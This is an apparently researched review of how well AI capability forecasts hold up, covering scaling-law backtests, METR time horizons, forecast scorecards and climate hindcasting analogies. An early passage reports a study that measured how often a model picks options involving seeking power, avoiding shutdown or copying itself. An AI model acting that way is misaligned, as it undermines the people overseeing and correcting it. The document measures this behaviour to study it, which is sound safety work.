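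The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (about fiftyfold). If 72 percent of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors were mostly in very small probabilities, because the experiment measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key ingredient, the forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

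Underestimating risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The method underestimated risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the worst ones.

The researchers also forecast misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On the questions that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors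 were 14 and 18 points. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

These forecasts all cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and they depend on future queries resembling the test queries. Attackers change their methods when they find one that works, and users put models to new uses as the models improve. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on real queries after release, which would let a developer see the risk rising before the first failure.

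## Backtests on models already released

Most of the tests so far required a series of closely related models, which researchers usually had to train themselves. Outsiders can't do that for the leading companies' models, but they can collect public benchmark scores for models from many developers and hold out the larger or later ones. Researchers call this design observational because the analyst doesn't control how the models were trained.

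Unlike the models in a ladder, public models also differ in architecture, training text and post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and pointed out that they do not depend on reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5.

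The analyst can split the models into a fitting set and a test set by compute or by release date, though only a split by date is strictly a backtest. A split by compute tests extrapolation to larger models, but it can put a small model from 2024 in the fitting set and a large one from 2023 in the test set, which no forecaster in 2023 could have done.

### Scores against compute

David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI was an early test of this kind and split models by compute. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Developers divide compute between parameters and data in different ways, so Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss and calculated how much compute an optimally divided run would need to reach that loss. He then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this "scaled compute" to benchmark scores.

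Extrapolations of aggregate scores on BIG-Bench (a large collection of language tasks) and similar benchmarks had an average error of 6 percentage points over one order of magnitude, and larger errors beyond that. The method also required models that had already made some progress. The error was below 10 percent on more than half of the individual tasks but far larger on a few, especially multiple-choice tasks.

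Krajewski and colleagues used a single training recipe, extrapolated slightly less far than Owen, and missed by only 2.0 points, even though they predicted individual benchmarks. Much of Owen's larger error therefore probably comes from mixing training recipes, although the two studies used different benchmarks.

Owen also extrapolated beyond the data, predicting that BIG-Bench scores would pass 80 percent, the study's figure for humans, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. Owen put the chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 90 percent. Checking the forecast requires knowing how much compute was used to train the models that passed 80 percent, which leading developers now mostly keep secret.

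### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), accounted for some developers getting more out of their compute than others. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

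The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. The first is close to an overall average, since a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The law then has two parts:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

score = σ(β·S + α)

S stands for a model's three components, C for its training compute and σ for the logistic function. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families, while β and α are the same for all models. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with the same capabilities should get the same score on a new task.

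Within each of the 12 families plotted, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though many families have only three to five models, which makes a close fit easier to get. The slopes varied widely. Ten times the compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family, so a single curve from compute to score across all families would fit badly.

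For the main test, they fitted the second equation to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama-2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the other 30. They chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Task | Prediction from compute | Prediction from components |
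|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The compute limit for the two arithmetic tasks was cut to a quarter of the original, because under the higher limit so many models in the fit were already near perfect that the prediction was trivial.

The comparison in the table is uneven because the components come from the large model's own scores on standard benchmarks, which don't exist until the model is trained. The test therefore checks only the second step of a two-step forecast. It shows that a sudden jump on one task can follow smoothly from performance on others, which helps someone with a new model predict what else it can do. A developer planning a run would also have to predict the components by extrapolating the family's own trend from a handful of smaller models.

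Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well instruction-tuned models would work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. On each of two agent benchmarks, they held out the top-scoring tenth of models: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, and GPT-4 alone on the other. The typical errors were 1.5 and 6 points, respectively, but with so few models held out, the difference may be chance.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" registered its curves in advance, which is unusual for this kind of work. It published them in May 2024 with a promise to check them after four months. By September, the researchers had collected 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which used about 450 times the compute of the largest run in the main fit. They reported that the curves extrapolated accurately to these models. The registered curves predict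 a model's performance on harder tasks from its standard benchmark scores, but they don't predict those scores. Because the curves level off at 100 percent, they are also bound to look accurate on any task that strong new models do almost perfectly.

### Forecasts for AI agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for forecasting the benchmark scores of the best future models. Each method started from either training compute or release date, and predicted the score directly or through an intermediate measure. That measure was either the first principal component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

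They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Only models that set a new best score counted. These are the typical errors over six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
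| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Predicting from date through the principal component gave the lowest error. Pimpale and colleagues instead used Elo for their forecasts, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack scores on the benchmarks needed to calculate the component. The 1.3-point difference in error is also small given how few models set records.

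The backtest was also shorter than the forecasts it was meant to support. Some test periods lasted only two months, whereas Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which made the forecasts public on 24 February 2025, looked ahead to January 2026 and beyond. It gave one forecast for a simple agent, with basic tools and little tuning, and another for the best agent anyone had built:

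| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

SWE-bench Verified has the clearest outcome. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest scores published by January 2026, so the forecast for the best agent was about 6 points too high. The benchmark's maintainers got about 74 percent from the same model with their minimal agent, which has only a command line, so the forecast for simple agents was about 20 points too low.

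When the researchers made the forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent with their simple agent and 62.2 percent with the best public agent using it. Measured against a guess that these scores would not change, the forecast for the best agent has a skill score of about 0.67 and the one for simple agents about 0.5. Both forecasts were useful, but together they badly overestimated the gap between the best and simple agents, which was about 7 points instead of the predicted 33.

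The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nearly all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. They were right about simple agents. Developers have since trained models to plan and check their own work, which previously required an elaborate agent program. The forecast for the best agents may have been too high partly because the fitted curve had a ceiling of 100 percent. The real ceiling is lower if some of the test's problems are faulty.

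Cybench and RE-Bench are harder to score because developers run different subsets of the tasks and allow different numbers of attempts. Some of the forecasts were also too vague to be proven wrong. For example, the 95 percent interval for the date when agents would match experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### What the best models reach at a given compute

Fine-tuned versions of the same base model can have very different scores despite sharing the same pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how high scores reach at each level of compute instead of the average score. Their "capability boundary" is the score that 98 percent of post-trained models fall at or below. They used the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because odd results are common on public leaderboards.

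One study fitted an S-shaped curve to about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 2 percent of models lie above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems.

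To test whether the boundaries hold over time, they divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. They scored only levels of compute that both periods covered, so this tested extrapolation in time but not in compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, too many new models scored above the old boundary.

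A margin of 2 points is less strict than it looks when the target is for 98 percent of models to fall below the boundary. If only 96 percent of new models do, twice as many exceed it as should. A boundary that is too high can't fail the test, since even one set at a score of 100 percent for every level of compute would cover every model and be only 2 points off. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported the penalty used in the fitting, which rises when the boundary is too high. On new models, the S-shaped curve's penalty was 21 percent lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute, which is a skill score of about 0.2. Knowing a model's compute thus helps, but not enormously.

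They then tested about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. MATH was again the main exception, and its boundary had risen mostly at high compute.

The exceptions, the boundaries that moved, are the ones that depend most on post-training. Base models score far below the boundary on MATH and IFEval. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, they already score close to it, so post-training adds little. A curve drawn against pretraining compute cannot predict improvements in post-training.

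The boundary is even less stable when fitted to model size instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH between the earliest and latest releases, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Part of this rise could have occurred even if the boundary in compute were stable, because developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, which takes more compute.

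### Leaked questions, selected models and relatives

Some public benchmark questions end up in training data. Later models have had more chances to see them, so a curve fitted to early models may predict too little progress. Leaks can also make a backtest look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which training models on the test task made their scores appear more predictable. If every developer trains on the same kind of questions, differences between training recipes matter less.

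Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older test, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). They concluded that modest leaks remain possible. The test could also miss some leaks because all 90 models came out after MATH-500. If newer models have seen more MATH-500 questions, their predicted AIME scores are too high, which would hide an advantage on AIME.

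Public data also over-represent training runs that went well, because a company that trains a disappointing model may never release it. This selection bias matters little for forecasting the best model on the market next year, but it makes the data a poor guide to what a developer's next run will achieve.

A capability boundary also depends on who enters the leaderboard. Suppose 100 careful developers each release one model at the same level of compute, so that the 98th percentile is roughly the second-best score. If hobbyists add 900 weaker models at that level, the 98th percentile falls to roughly the twentieth-best score, although no model has got worse.

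Models fine-tuned from the same base model are not independent observations. Suppose 5,000 fine-tuned models come from 50 base models, 100 from each, and half of the variation in their scores comes from the base model. They would estimate the average score only about as precisely as 100 independent models. Related models can also end up in both the fitting set and the test set. In the main test by Ruan and colleagues, the smallest Llama-2 model was in the fit and the larger ones were in the test, so the curve had already been fitted to a model made with the same recipe. Holding out whole families would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they plotted MATH results separately for newer models from base families already on the leaderboard and for models from new families.

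### Compute that outsiders have to guess

Analysts can usually calculate an open model's training compute from its published parameter and token counts, but they have to estimate it for most leading commercial models, and the estimates can be badly wrong. In 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Simon Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet should not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less", and relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models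 could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the whole curve would shift sideways, and forecasts for models with equally inflated estimates would still be right. Forecasts go wrong when accurate estimates are mixed with inaccurate ones. In an invented example, an open model with a known 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40 percent, and a commercial model with a true 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP scores 70 percent. A logistic curve through these two points predicts 89 percent at 10²⁷ FLOP. If the analyst overestimates the commercial model's compute fourfold, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the curve is flatter and predicts only 80 percent.

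Random errors in compute estimates also tend to flatten the curve, even when the estimates are too high as often as too low. An analyst can check how much this matters by dividing the doubtful estimates by four and refitting, and can rerun an old forecast if the developer later publishes the true figure.

Better compute figures would not remove the differences in efficiency between developers. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports an argument by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. A forecaster who uses release dates does not have to guess compute, but has to assume that developers' spending will keep growing and their algorithms will keep improving at past rates.

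## Dated forecasts of AI progress, scored against events

While a scaling law predicts the result of a particular training run, a dated forecast predicts what the best model will be able to do at a certain time, whoever trains it and by whatever method. Extending a trend over calendar time therefore assumes that companies' spending on compute, the efficiency of their algorithms, and the effort they put into the benchmark in question will keep changing at their past rates.

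This makes a correct forecast harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow fourfold in a year and better algorithms to triple what each unit of compute achieves, for a twelvefold gain. If compute only doubles but algorithms improve sixfold, the forecast comes true even though both assumptions were wrong. A failed forecast is just as ambiguous, because nobody can rerun 2025 with one factor changed, the way Metz could retrain the wide network with a lower learning rate. All forecasts for a given year are also scored against the same events, so a single unexpected advance can make every cautious forecaster wrong.

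### The time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages their successful times, and fits a curve to each model's results:

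p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) derives the 80 percent horizon from the same curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 66 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and 26 percent on an eight-hour one.

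In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI systems would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has called the time-horizon benchmark the best one for extrapolating to very capable AI.

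The month-long tasks are not forecast until 2030, but the pace can already be checked against later models. The table extends the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute time horizon.

| Model | Release | Horizon on the seven-month trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | About 5 hours |
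| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | About 12 hours |

The trend would not have reached a 12-hour horizon until about May 2027, so progress was about 15 months ahead of it. Measured in doublings, the forecast for Opus 4.6 has a skill score of about 0.4 against a baseline of no change from 50 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 5.3 hours implies a doubling about every 130 days.

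ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already noticed the faster pace in August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by that August, but it did not.

### A yardstick that is running out

METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

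A good forecast can go without a score if the tasks are too short to test it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The task set cannot reliably measure a 24-hour horizon, so a precise score requires longer tasks, and adding them may shift the scale.

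The growth rate appears more dependable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

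Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. In results from 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On the seven-month doubling trend, the best models went from 3 to 30 minutes between mid-2022 and late 2024, so the speed-up in horizon growth since then probably understates how much faster the models improved.

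The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They are self-contained and have success criteria a computer can check. METR times people who have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

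### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capabilities for acceleration: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Benchmarks become useless for comparing models once every model scores near 100 percent, so old and new models have often taken different tests. The index gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, chosen so that

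expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

comes as close as possible to all the known scores, with σ again the logistic function. Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 120 and 150. A model with an ability of 130 should score 73 percent on the easier one and 12 percent on the harder one, and a model with an ability of 150 should score 95 and 50 percent. Models that have taken both tests link those that have taken only one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

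Epoch AI tested for acceleration by backtesting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. The ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Developers have not targeted that setting in recent training, but WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect.

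Across the three measures that sped up, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single smooth curve can't jump, so it bends gradually and fits the models on either side of the change poorly. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, which arrived in the same months.

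The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so nobody could have fitted a line to such models before then. The two-line model explains the break well in retrospect but doesn't predict the next one, just as a broken power law can't locate a break beyond its data.

Whether the ECI shows acceleration also depends partly on its scale, which is a convention. Another equally legitimate scale could turn a gently accelerating curve into a straight line. A sudden change of slope would still appear after any smooth change of scale, so the evidence for a break in 2024 is more robust than the evidence for steady acceleration.

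### The curve that levelled off too soon

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

This claim can be scored because an S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The record models on either side of the inflection date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, so its ceiling must have been around three and a half hours. METR had published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, two months before the paper appeared. The estimate for Opus 4.6 came soon afterwards,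 and even the lower end of its interval is well above the ceiling.

METR's exponential typically missed the same 15 models by about 18 minutes, so the S-curve fitted them more closely despite its impossible ceiling. METR had warned that when a forecaster has seen only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The seven-month trend was also far too low for Opus 4.6, but a shorter doubling time would correct that. Changing the S-curve's growth rate would not correct its error, because its forecasts still could not exceed the ceiling.

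Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a model's horizon is the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. They estimated that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. By then, the best models were too capable for the old task set. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which counts against a plateau in mid-2026. Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts rather than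 offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They had also said that a new breakthrough could restart growth, a caveat that would make their model compatible with almost any result.

### The scorecards

The largest scored set of forecasts for 2025 comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Epoch AI compared the median answer of the survey's 421 respondents with the results at the end of the year. The skill scores below measure each forecast against a guess that the best score would stay where it was just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

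| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |

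The largest forecast error was on Cybench, at 20 points. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. But SWE-bench has the lowest skill score, because the benchmark score moved only 9 points during the year and the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some respondents answered before the survey's organisers updated the starting score from 55 percent, and with 55 percent as the baseline, the skill score would be 0.73. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held the benchmark score down, since the models it has run have together solved 87 percent of the problems.

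The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. They put the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical and biological weapons, and 65 percent for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time, although three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

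*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made bolder predictions, including a rapid takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75 percent. A year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

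The 65 percent average covers some very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80 percent horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast but 0.66 times the pace of the published one, because the published graph contained an error. The 65 percent figure is an average over categories of prediction, whereas an average over individual predictions gives 75 percent and the median gives 84. The forecasters also used the 65 percent figure to push back their takeoff date, which assumes that progress in 2025 indicates how fast an unprecedented takeoff would be.

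Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most forecasts. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

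The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

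Todd attributes some errors to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Epoch AI later found that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new. Todd also treated percentage points as equal steps, but on a logistic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes nearly as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

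These graders are not independent of the forecasters they grade. Epoch AI wrote its scorecard with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, and the survey's questions followed that scenario's concerns. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves, and Todd's comparison includes Todd's own forecasts. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because most of the forecasts were public numbers, but they will find it harder to correct for the choice of questions. A survey built around automatically graded benchmarks covers the work on which AI has improved fastest.

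### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that the extrapolated horizons are far longer than those companies find in their own work. Naam used the ECI to estimate that the best model on 1 September 2026 should have an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. Naam's central estimates for real tasks were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which makes the extrapolated horizon 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did.

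OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are changing the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports its main result, that agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work.

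The best reply starts with the choice of an 80 percent success threshold. OpenAI's 46 percent result implies a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, far longer than 12 minutes. Real work also includes tasks that no agent could complete, because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to something it needs. A hypothetical model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.8 has an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 46 minutes. If 15 percent of its tasks are impossible, it must succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80 percent horizon then drops to 19 minutes, while its 50 percent horizon drops only to 6.4 hours.

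The two sides also measure time differently. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need 20 minutes for a job that would take a METR contractor two hours. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since METR considers even its 50 percent horizons unreliable above 16 hours. Naam's ratios are therefore stronger evidence against extending the trend and applying it to real research than against METR's measurements.

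Even so, a sizeable gap remains between performance on METR's tasks and on real tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50 percent horizon on METR's tasks about five times as long as the one OpenAI's agents achieved on real tasks months later. METR also found evidence of this gap when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

Impossible tasks and better-informed staff could explain a short horizon but not its slow growth, because they would shorten the horizon by roughly the same factor every month. Researchers may be handing over messier work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI could test this by running each new model on a fixed set of past internal tasks. So far, the evidence for slow growth is four months of data from one company.

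Anthropic's data might show a different trend. METR examined the company's internal evidence and, according to Newsroom America's summary, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot compare that evidence with OpenAI's.

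## Which climate hindcasting practices carry over to AI

Climate modellers, like AI forecasters, have to extend their models to conditions nobody has observed, and they have been checking the results for much longer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, draw the comparison themselves. They write that forecasting when AI will match people at most work "more closely resembles early-stage climate projection" than weather forecasting, because the field has few independent models and the events are too rare to give regular feedback. They want influential AI forecasts to face the kind of scrutiny that climate models face, including challenges to their main assumptions and comparisons with outcomes. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and RAND researchers checked and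 revised it.)

Climate science also has more specific practices to offer. The AI versions suggested below are proposals, and most of them are untried.

### Hindcasts and old projections

The weakness of a climate hindcast is that the modellers already know the historical record and may have adjusted the model's uncertain parameters with it in mind. The alternative is to score an old projection against observations from the years after its publication.

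In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) scored 17 projections from models published from 1970 onwards against observations up to 2017. They found 14 by searching the literature up to the early 1990s for every paper that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide. They took one more from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body.

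The distinction between hindcasts and old projections applies unchanged to AI, with held-out tests and backtests corresponding to hindcasts and registered forecasts to old projections. The systematic search is also worth copying, because AI scorecards mostly grade forecasts that the graders chose or wrote. AI forecasters get their results sooner than climate forecasters did. Nearly all the climate models in the study were obsolete by the time anyone could score them, whereas Marin's largest run finished about three months after it began.

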